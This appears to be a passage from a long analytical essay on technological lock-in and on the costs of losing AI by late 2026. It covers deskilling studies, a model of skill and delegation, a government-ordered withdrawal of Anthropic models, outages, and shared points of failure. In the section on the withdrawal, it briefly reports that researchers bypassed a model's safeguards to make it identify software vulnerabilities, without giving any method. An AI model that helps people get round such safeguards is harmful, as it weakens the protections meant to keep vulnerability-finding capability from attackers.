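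Lock-in can outlast all of a system's original parts, because the parts wear out at different times and people replace each one to fit the others. A household whose boiler fails buys one that fits its pipes, and when the pipes fail it buys pipes that fit the new boiler.

A technology is cheaper to replace when its replacement can use more of what has already been built around it. In 1886 most railways in the American South had a gauge of five feet, about three inches wider than the northern standard. Over two days, crews moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track. They had prepared many of the wheels in advance, and the bridges, stations and embankments could stay as they were. Ammonia plants that switch to hydrogen made with electricity can also keep using existing equipment. Populations have also grown as technology has supported more people, and a population too large for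 the old farming methods to feed cannot simply return to them.

### Scrapping the old method

An old method usually has fixed costs, which are shared among fewer people as users leave. If a service costs $10 million a year to run, 100,000 users would each pay $100, but 10,000 users would each have to pay $1,000. Every departure gives the remaining users another reason to leave, so the method can disappear without anyone deciding that society no longer needs it.

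Sometimes a government decides to shut down the alternative to a new technology. Before satellite navigation, ships and aircraft found their position with Loran-C, a network of radio transmitters on land. The United States switched off its transmitters in 2010 because they seemed redundant now that GPS existed, and it expected to save about $190 million over five years. But satellite signals are weak and fairly easy to jam. By the time Congress passed a law in 2018 calling for a land-based backup to GPS's timing signal, the Coast Guard had demolished some of the old masts. Maintaining Loran-C would have cost perhaps $40 million a year. That is little compared with the damage a long GPS failure could do, but such a failure might never have happened, while the saving was certain.

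Some old methods are also slow to bring back. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million in 1960. At 10% growth a year, the 1960 herd would have taken about 23 years to return to its old size. Farmers would also have had to switch land from other crops to animal feed, which took up roughly a quarter of American cropland before tractors arrived.

### Technologies that people abandoned

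Societies have abandoned technologies that these feedbacks had entrenched. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and within a few decades most of the world's petrol contained it. Lead damages the brain, especially in children. It also ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers began fitting widely in 1975 to meet limits on exhaust fumes. New cars then needed unleaded petrol, so filling stations had to stock it, and demand for leaded petrol fell each year as older cars were scrapped. The investment feedback now favoured unleaded petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

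Drivers hardly noticed the switch to unleaded petrol, because refiners raised the octane in other ways for perhaps a cent or two a gallon. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, largely because finding a substitute that suits all their engines has taken much longer.

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans and to clean electronics. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production. Rich countries had almost stopped making them by 1996 and the rest of the world by 2010. Refrigerator makers switched to other chemicals. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well. Electronics firms came closest to doing without such chemicals, because some found a way of soldering that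 left nothing to clean off and so stopped cleaning.

In both cases, people gave up an ingredient but kept the function it served, and went on driving and refrigerating food. People rarely give up the function itself, and when they do, it tends to be one that few people used. When Concorde retired in 2003, its passengers went back to the slower aircraft that everyone else was already flying on.

Lead and CFCs are also favourable cases, because both had fairly cheap substitutes that fitted into existing industries. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy after more than thirty years of climate treaties. For AI, the nearest equivalent to removing lead would be replacing a harmful model with a safer one that does the same work, while giving up AI altogether would be more like giving up petrol.

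### Skills that people stop using

Refiners could remove lead from petrol without drivers having to relearn how to drive. But AI takes over parts of people's work that need judgement, so giving it up may require skills that have weakened. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced a polyp-spotting AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen doctors, who had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed the 1,443 in the study. The share in which the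 doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Other changes may explain the fall, however. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference was not statistically significant. One would expect a lower rate even with AI if the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not adjust for everything. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.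 The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

The result may also reflect a shift in attention more than a loss of skill. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They think this is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

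A later trial tested what happens when the AI goes away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
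|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. But the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone, which seems plausible for doctors with years of practice.

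People who never learned a skill cannot recover it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, teachers reviewed a mathematics topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their books, with a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a version that was given the solutions and offered hints instead of answers.

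The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower (5.4 points out of 100) than those who had used books, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the book group. The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when asked just for the answer, but Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that students used it as a crutch. Those students didn't believe they had learned less.

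The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment cannot show how long the gap lasted. It took place in one school with a model that is now very old. Other uses of chatbots can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 210 American undergraduates ordinary ChatGPT while they learned a new topic and wrote an essay. Those students scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI, and were still ahead a week later. Only 16% had used AI to draft text, while 44% had asked it to explain difficult ideas. AI access also increased rule-breaking during the test, so part of the immediate gain may come from cheating.

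How students use AI seems to matter more than whether they have it. Over a generation, students failing to learn a skill is probably a bigger danger than workers forgetting it, because everyone who has the skill now will retire.

### A model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues combine skill loss and adoption in one model, and conclude that people can become trapped. The equation for human skill $H$ appeared earlier: skill grows with practice and fades as people delegate a larger share $D$ of their tasks. A second equation describes delegation:

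$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K - H)\,D(1 - D) + \delta\, D(1 - D)\,\bar{D}$$

Delegation grows when the AI's ability $K$ exceeds people's skill, at a speed set by $\gamma$. It grows faster when other people delegate too, and this effect depends on the average share delegated, $\bar{D}$, and the strength of social pressure, $\delta$.

If $K$ is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. People's starting point determines which one they reach. At $K = 1$, the full-skill outcome stops being stable.

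The paper's threshold of about 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people who follow these rules with some random variation. Average skill ends above 0.80 if $K$ is below 0.80, but it ends at 0.59 if $K = 0.85$ and at 0.16 if $K = 0.90$. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. Without the random variation, people who started with nearly full skill and almost no delegation would keep their skill at any $K$ below 1. The threshold therefore depends on the starting point and the random variation as well as on the AI, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis.

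They estimate $K$ by dividing AI scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by human experts' scores. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025, so by this measure AI passed the threshold years ago. But exam scores don't reliably show how much of a job people can hand over to AI.

The calibration is thin. For each of four fields, the paper takes one measured decline and calculates the forgetting rate that would produce it:

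$$\beta = -\frac{\ln(1 - \text{decline})}{t}$$

The Polish colonoscopy result, a relative fall of 21% over 12 weeks, gives a decay rate of 0.020 a week. The Turkish exam result, a 17% shortfall over four sessions, gives 0.047 a session. A model with one free parameter can always match a single result, so these matches don't test the model, as acknowledged in the paper. The 17% also reflects how much less the Turkish students learned than their classmates, not how much they forgot.

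A second fit uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. It matches 102 data points closely with three parameters. But the average score in rich countries fell by only about 6%, and such a gentle decline is no evidence of a sudden collapse at a threshold. Many other things that could have affected scores also changed in those years.

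### Relearning from zero

By the paper's own skill equation, as noted earlier, people who start from nothing and stop delegating regain half of full skill after about $4.6/\alpha$, and not the $100/\alpha$ that its stated timescale implies. The derivation is short. With $D = 0$ the forgetting term disappears, which leaves $dH/dt = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)$. Separating the variables gives

$$\frac{dH}{(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)} = \alpha\,dt$$

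The left side splits into two simpler fractions:

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{H+\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{1-H}\right)dH = \alpha\,dt$$

Integrating from zero skill up to one half, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, gives

$$\alpha t = \frac{1}{1.01}\left(\ln\frac{0.51}{0.01} + \ln\frac{1}{0.5}\right) = \frac{3.93 + 0.69}{1.01} \approx 4.6$$

With the simulation's value of $\alpha = 0.05$, half of full skill returns after 92 time units. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000, which is $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, but its main text reports a recovery time of 77.8 for the same $\varepsilon$. The solution above gives almost exactly 77.8 if people start with 1% of full skill, so the paper's simulation appears to contradict its supplement.

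How long this is in years depends on the learning speed $\alpha$, which nobody has measured well. The fit to school scores gives 0.013, presumably per year, and at that speed it would take about 350 years to reach half of full skill. But the same fit places the average 15-year-old of 2003 at 0.64 of full capability, which a child starting from zero would need about 400 years to reach. The fitted number may describe how national averages drift, but it can't be the speed at which people learn from teachers and books.

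The second equation is the greater obstacle to a planned exit. Suppose people have lost all their skill, an AI with $K = 0.9$ is still available, and a ban reduces delegation to 1% but then lapses. With the simulation's settings ($\gamma = \delta = 0.5$), delegation climbs back to half of all tasks in about nine time units, while skill is still below 1%. People in the model stay dependent mainly because they resume delegating long before they have time to relearn.

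Limiting delegation would preserve more skill. With the simulation's learning and forgetting rates ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.03$), skill settles at about 41% if people always delegate half their tasks, and at about 85% if they delegate a fifth. Requiring people to do just 20% of tasks without AI helps much less, raising final skill in the simulation from 0.16 to 0.31. That is still less than a third of full skill, though the paper presents it as preserving 92% more capability.

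If people suddenly lost AI, they would have nothing to delegate to and would have to practise doing the work themselves. How long that took would depend on how much skill remained and who was left to teach them. Aviation has prepared for a similar loss. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots fly by hand more often, so that they could still do it if the autopilot failed.

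## What the loss of AI would cost at the end of 2026

AI services sometimes fail, as autopilots do, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks. Usage data from those weeks suggest that most people used something else. This is only partly reassuring, because those users had lost just two models and could still choose among hundreds.

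"Losing AI" could mean losing one model, one company's models, every AI service sold over the internet, or every copy of every model. The bigger the loss, the less evidence there is about it, because the world has never lost all its AI services at once.

### How much people use it

OpenAI says it has more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. A Stack Overflow survey cited by the investor Tunguz found that 84% of software developers use AI tools but only 29% trust them. Many now use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that in May 2026 more than 70% of people using the company's coding agent, Codex, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour.

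Most companies use AI less deeply. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports the share of weekly users who use plugins, which connect agents to a company's data and tools. The share is 9% at typical firms, 21% at the leading firms and 95% inside OpenAI. Plugin use is a crude sign of dependence, but a better one than the number of users. Without AI, an employee who has a chatbot draft emails could go back to writing them, but a company whose orders pass through an agent would have to find another way to process them.

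OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest AI users on record. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher every day. They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

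Spending measures use, and says little about how the researchers would manage without agents. A survey of 101 research staff comes closer. Asked what they would trade to keep their agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If they are right, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without. If output is proportional to headcount, losing the agents would then cut a team's output by 40%. If extra people add less and less, so that output grows only with the square root of headcount, the loss is

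$$1 - \sqrt{0.6} \approx 23\%$$

In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These are guesses by enthusiastic users at a company that sells the product. Even if they are accurate, losing AI would slow the company's research, which would seriously harm few people outside the company, and some people would welcome the slowdown.

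### Who would be hurt

Hospitals use AI mostly for paperwork and for help with reading scans. American regulators have authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use it. Doctors can still read scans unaided, though the colonoscopy studies suggest they might do it a little less well. The most urgent use is probably software that spots a likely stroke on a scan and alerts a specialist. Without it, hospitals would go back to telephoning specialists, and the minutes lost would matter for some patients. But much of this software is specialized and runs separately from the large language models, so it would keep working if ChatGPT failed.

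Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Without it, they could use older statistical forecasts and keep more generators in reserve, which would cost money. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) warns about AI's growing integration into physical infrastructure, but for now people and conventional software still do most of the work of keeping power and water flowing.

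Some people would lose a good deal. A blind person may use AI many times a day to read labels and mail. Be My Eyes, an app that uses AI to describe images, began by connecting blind users to sighted volunteers by video, and it still has those volunteers to fall back on. Companies that replaced their support staff with chatbots often have no similar backup, and their customers would face long waits while the companies hired new staff.

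AI is hardest to replace in computer security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organizations a model called Mythos to search their software for flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that they had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. Mozilla patched 271 in a single version of Firefox, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Human experts could not have checked so much code in the same time. Defenders need this speed partly because attackers also have AI, so they would be in more danger if attackers kept stolen or openly published copies than if both sides lost AI.

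A sudden loss of all AI at the end of 2026 would be very expensive and would harm some people badly, but it probably would not interrupt food, water or electricity for long. By the definition used here, some companies and individuals already depend on AI, but society as a whole mostly does not.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. It could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend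 access to Fable 5*, Anthropic told customers that its other models would keep running. By 9:59 pm, according to AI Central's *Grounded*, software that called either model got an error message pointing to an older one, Opus 4.8. Fable returned on 1 July.

The government acted because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. More than 100 security experts made a similar point in an open letter, calling models of this class "not uniquely good" at this work, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The experts meant to show that the order was pointless, but if they were right, users also had good substitutes. Some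 Glasswing members still had the older preview version of Mythos.

Few people had come to rely on Fable in three days. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which uses data from a service that passes requests from customers' software to many models, shows that Fable received 22 requests in its first four days for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* says that Indian companies had only recently begun experimenting with the models. It also quotes an executive as saying that hundreds of millions of people had been using the technology, which is hard to believe of a model three days old.

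*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives weekly figures from OpenRouter, which also passes requests to many models. They count tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The last column here is the total multiplied by Anthropic's share:

| Week in June | All models | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable) | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion |
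| 9–15 (release and withdrawal) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 6.0 trillion |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.6 trillion |

The post is partly right that Anthropic lost customers to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, but GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and would have attracted users anyway. The post also puts the GLM family's earlier share at zero, although by its own daily figures the previous version had nearly 2%. Anthropic still handled over a fifth more text in the last week of June than in the week before Fable existed. Most of its customers probably stayed with its older models or went back to them.

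Customers of Vercel and OpenRouter can switch models by changing a name in their software, so the shutdown was easier for them to handle than for most. Companies with a direct contract and software tuned to one model would take longer to switch. The Indian executives interviewed by NDTV described shock and advised using several suppliers, but gave no figures for what the shutdown had cost.

Some effects came later. On 12 July the developer Simon Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users simply because access to Fable was so uncertain. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the order signalled to other countries that they should not build their future on American AI. A second American supplier might not have helped them much. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was itself waiting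 for government approval in late June. The government still had not published its framework for such decisions in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that nobody outside the government knew which models it covered.

### Outages, and a ban in Italy

The best measurement of what people do without AI may still come from Italy in 2023. On 31 March that year, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. After the ban, experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code, perhaps because they stopped struggling with bad suggestions. Some Italians got round the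 ban, so the study measures only a partial loss. Programmers in 2023 pasted snippets from a chatbot, and losing an agent that does a day's work would disrupt their work more.

Most outages come with much poorer data. On 10 June 2025 a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers, and about a third of ChatGPT requests failed at the worst point. OpenAI published the error rate, but the error rate doesn't show what users lost or what they did instead.

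In October 2025 a fault in the system that tracks addresses for one Amazon database spread to more than 100 other Amazon cloud services. The disruption took hours to clear up, according to Forrester's *Incident Management Has Outgrown Its Playbook* (2026). Many businesses went offline, including the AI search company Perplexity. CyberCube, a firm that models risks for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. That range is wide and covers everything that ran on Amazon's cloud, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of losing AI.

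### Copies, and the chips to run them

A trained AI model is easier to duplicate than an ammonia plant. The model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy, as Lawfare explains. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Running it takes one or two servers, each with eight AI chips and costing several hundred thousand dollars.

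Some developers publish their models' weights, and these "open-weight" models are a strong safeguard against losing a supplier. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so neither a bankruptcy nor a government order can easily remove existing copies. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's service, and roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers used one. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed models, so users who lost every closed model would go back a few months in capability, if they could find chips to run the open ones.

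Chips are the harder part. Anthropic handled 32% of Vercel's tokens in June. If all its models had failed, the other suppliers would have needed to handle

$$\frac{32}{68} \approx 47\%$$

more than before. They could do that at once only if they had been using about two-thirds of their capacity or less, and companies rarely leave so many expensive chips idle. They would probably ration, with slower answers and smaller models for customers who paid least.

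The difficult work would also be the hardest to move to other models. Open-weight models accounted for under 4% of spending on Vercel, because customers mostly used them for cheap, high-volume jobs. Four American companies received 95% of the spending. Anthropic alone received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app building, where mistakes have serious consequences.

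People are the other substitute for AI. Almost everyone with more than four years in a job learned it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Without AI, they would be slower and out of practice at some things, but most could do the work. As they retire, fewer people will be able to work without AI, unless employers train new staff to do so.

An AI service restarts quickly by industrial standards. If the chips, power and network are intact, the servers reload the weights from storage within minutes or hours. Recovery can still take far longer than the failure did. In 2024, according to Forrester, a wrongly configured piece of equipment brought down AT&T's American mobile network within three minutes. Engineers reversed the change but needed hours to restore service.

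A long blackout would be worse. Many data centres have only enough generator fuel for a day or two. Engineers restarting a grid in small blocks would reconnect waterworks and hospitals before data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. AI might therefore come back later than most other services, even with perfect backups.

### One fault in many places

A second supplier helps much less if even a small share of failures have a common cause. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for

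$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01\%$$

of the time, or 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause that stops both at once. The total for each is unchanged, but both are now down together for about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours.

Rival AI services share weak points, so a customer who pays for two as insurance can still lose both. In November 2025, an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, and ChatGPT and Claude both became hard to reach for several hours. The US government's power to stop American models is another shared weak point, and so is the production of advanced chips, which relies on one Dutch company's machines.

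Models themselves can also cause common-mode failure. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models. If a thousand hospitals check prescriptions with one model that misses a dangerous combination of drugs, all thousand have that flaw from the first day. Local copies protect the hospitals from an outage at the supplier, but each copy has the same flaw. Different products may share it too, because a few models and datasets dominate the field, as Schön and colleagues note. Ammonia plants also share designs, but a blocked valve in one plant doesn't block the valves in the others.

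### Rebuilding it

If every copy of the leading models vanished but the chips survived, companies would have to train new models, which would take months and tens of thousands of chips. A dozen or more organizations in the United States, China and Europe know how to do this. Fewer can build some of the machines that make chips. Such a loss is unlikely, because deleting every copy of a popular open-weight model would require finding thousands of drives.

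The people who would do the rebuilding now use AI for much of their work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that traffic has fallen on a help channel where OpenAI's researchers used to ask colleagues for advice, and that one team closed its human-staffed support sessions. Researchers at the company credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but some said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex.

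This resembles the loop between gas and electricity in Texas, where each industry needs the other to restart, but the dependence is not yet strong. OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users, so people still do or correct most of that work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can need substantial correction. Doing and correcting this work keeps OpenAI's researchers in practice.

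Replacing the chips would take much longer than retraining the models. If chip production stopped, existing chips would run for some years and AI would decline slowly, giving people time to adapt. If the existing chips were destroyed too, AI couldn't be rebuilt until the chip industry recovered.

### If AI runs the grid

This would change if AI came to operate power grids and factories. Losing AI could then mean losing electricity, which water supplies and harvests depend on. The power could also fail too fast for people to step in. In April 2025 the Spanish grid went from its first large disconnection to a total blackout in under half a minute. If a model makes decisions at that speed, only another automatic system that is already running can replace it.

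Losing AI could do similar damage even if AI controlled nothing. Suppose engineers still operate the grid but can no longer find a complicated fault without a model in a distant data centre. A blackout could cut them off from the model just when they needed it. Texas has partly dealt with the same problem by storing oil at some of its gas-fired power stations. Grid operators could similarly keep a copy of the model in the control room. A server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a diesel generator could run it on roughly 70 litres of fuel a day.

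That would be a cheap safeguard against a lost connection, but it wouldn't help if the model had caused the blackout. In that case, the operators would need a backup that doesn't share the model's flaws, such as simpler control software, and staff who regularly practise restarting the grid without AI. Utilities may find the staff harder to justify than the server, because experienced people cost money every year and might never have to use the skill.

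### AI as a store of know-how

AI could also make industrial systems easier to rebuild. When few people know how to do something, a company could record them at work, interview them before they retire and train a model to teach their successors. The training data would include only what somebody had recorded, so the model would have missed the impurity that the warhead material Fogbank turned out to need. But AI also makes it easier to measure many more things and search the results for patterns, which might have revealed a link between the impurity and the good batches.

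In the simplified model of lost techniques from the section on supply chains, with $\alpha = 1/2$, people do best when half of them work on maintaining techniques. If AI halved the number of workers each technique needs, the same half of the population could maintain twice as many techniques. If people then lost AI, maintaining all those techniques would take the entire population and leave nobody to produce anything, so people would have to abandon about half of the techniques.

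Real economies are more complicated, but the danger is plausible. A loss of AI does less harm if companies use AI to preserve know-how and keep training people than if they use it as a reason to stop training, since the records are also out of reach when AI fails. Open-weight models on local machines would help, because they can answer questions about old techniques wherever there is a working computer and electricity.

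### Four systems compared

The table applies the first four questions to nitrogen, grids, the most advanced chips and AI. It also lists the weak points that could make many parts of each system fail together. The AI entries describe the end of 2026 and would go out of date first.

| | Synthetic nitrogen | Electricity grids | Advanced chips | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm from sudden loss** | Grave within about a year | Severe within days | Mostly economic, growing over years as equipment wears out | Large economic costs at once, direct danger to relatively few people |
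| **Substitutes** | Legumes, manure and sewage, over a generation | Local generators, while fuel lasts | Older chips, for most uses | Other models within hours if chips are free; people, more slowly |
| **Restart if intact** | Weeks | Hours to weeks | Days to weeks | Minutes to hours, with power and a network |
| **Who could rebuild it** | Companies in dozens of countries, over several years | Many engineers, but few transformer factories | One company for the key machines | A dozen or more organizations, in months if they have chips |
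| **Shared weak points** | Natural gas, shipping routes | Outside power for restarting, transformers | Single suppliers | Chips, power, network companies, government orders, flaws in shared models |

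## Whether AI is harder to understand and repair than industrial systems

People can depend on an industrial system that nobody fully understands. BASF, the German company that built the first ammonia plants, ran them for decades before chemists could explain how the catalyst worked. Critics often say that a lack of understanding sets AI apart from a power station, but AI differs from the ammonia plants mainly because its results are harder to check.

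### Three kinds of opacity

People call a system opaque for at least three reasons:

1. Its users don't understand it. Few people who switch on a kettle know how the grid keeps its frequency steady.
2. No one person understands all of it. Thousands of specialists each know part of a machine for printing chips, and none of them could explain the rest.
3. Nobody can explain how some part of it produces its behaviour, however many experts they bring together.

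Industrial systems such as supermarkets are fully opaque in the first two ways, and so are AI services, so the claim that AI is different in kind has to rest on unexplained mechanisms. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* described this problem in 2023. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic each unit of a trained network performs, but not why it produces the behaviour they see. This makes faults hard to diagnose and fix, and models hard to certify as safe.

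Industry has also relied on unexplained mechanisms. *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people used steam engines long before they understood the physics. Many boilers exploded in those years, so the example is only partly reassuring. The ammonia catalyst is a better test, because people came to depend on it for food.

### The ammonia catalyst

Nitrogen and hydrogen hardly react without a catalyst. Fritz Haber's best catalysts were osmium and uranium, but osmium is extremely rare, and traces of water or oxygen soon ruin the uranium. BASF bought nearly all the osmium it could find, about 100 kilograms, and looked for something cheaper.

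Alwin Mittasch, who led the search, suspected that a mixture might work better than any pure metal. His team built small test reactors that held a few grams of material in a removable cartridge, so they could run many trials side by side. In November 1909 they tried a piece of iron ore from northern Sweden, and it worked far better than pure iron had. An impurity mattered, as it did with Fogbank, but BASF's chemists discovered this by adding other substances to pure iron and testing each combination.

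By early 1912, according to the usual histories, they had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 materials. They settled on iron with small amounts of aluminium, potassium and calcium oxides, and manufacturers still use very similar recipes. The first full-scale plant opened at Oppau in September 1913.

At the time, nobody knew what happened on the surface of the iron. The main question was whether the nitrogen molecule split before or after hydrogen attached to it. In the 1930s Paul Emmett and Stephen Brunauer found that iron took up nitrogen about as slowly as the whole reaction ran, so this step probably limited the reaction's speed. They could not tell whether the nitrogen on the surface was in molecules or single atoms.

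Gerhard Ertl's group in Munich settled the question between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s. They put clean iron crystals in a vacuum chamber and used instruments that could identify atoms on the surface. They found single nitrogen atoms there, and the more hydrogen they added, the fewer nitrogen atoms remained. So the molecule splits first, and then each atom picks up hydrogen one step at a time:

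$$\mathrm{N_2 \rightarrow 2N, \qquad N \rightarrow NH \rightarrow NH_2 \rightarrow NH_3}$$

They also showed how potassium helps nitrogen molecules split. In 1985 two Danish physicists, Per Stoltze and Jens Nørskov, used measurements from such vacuum experiments to calculate an industrial reactor's output, and came close to the real figure. Ertl received the Nobel Prize in 2007.

The explanation therefore came roughly seventy years after the catalyst. By then more than a billion people were eating food grown with its product. This is a strong counterexample to the view that people should never rely on something nobody can explain.

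The comparison has a limit, though, because BASF's chemists knew a great deal about what the catalyst could do, even though they didn't know how it worked. Haber had measured how the balance between the gases and ammonia depends on temperature and pressure, and a catalyst cannot change that balance. At 500 °C and 200 atmospheres, at most about 18% of the gas can be ammonia. The nearest equivalent for AI is a scaling law, which predicts a model's average error from the amount of data and computing power used in training, but not how the model will answer a particular request.

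### Why people could rely on it

The catalyst was safe to use without an explanation of how it worked because it did one narrow thing, anyone with simple equipment could measure its output, and it behaved the same way each time if the gas was clean.

BASF did have failures it hadn't foreseen. Its early steel reactor tubes burst after about 80 hours because hot hydrogen was removing the carbon that made the steel strong. Carl Bosch solved this with a soft iron lining. The engineers could study the problem and test the solution because the tubes burst during trials, and a second tube in the same conditions would have burst too.

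A far worse failure came in September 1921, when a fertilizer store at Oppau exploded and killed more than 500 people. Workers had been loosening the caked fertilizer with dynamite, by some accounts about 20,000 times without trouble. But the company had recently changed how it dried the fertilizer, which probably made some of it easier to set off than what they had blasted safely before.

AI systems vary a good deal on the same conditions:

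| | One narrow task | Output can be measured | Same behaviour each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ammonia catalyst** | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Yes, with clean gas |
| **Software that spots polyps** | Yes | Partly, since missed polyps are hard to count | Mostly, until the cameras or patients change |
| **Coding agent** | No | Partly, by running tests | No |
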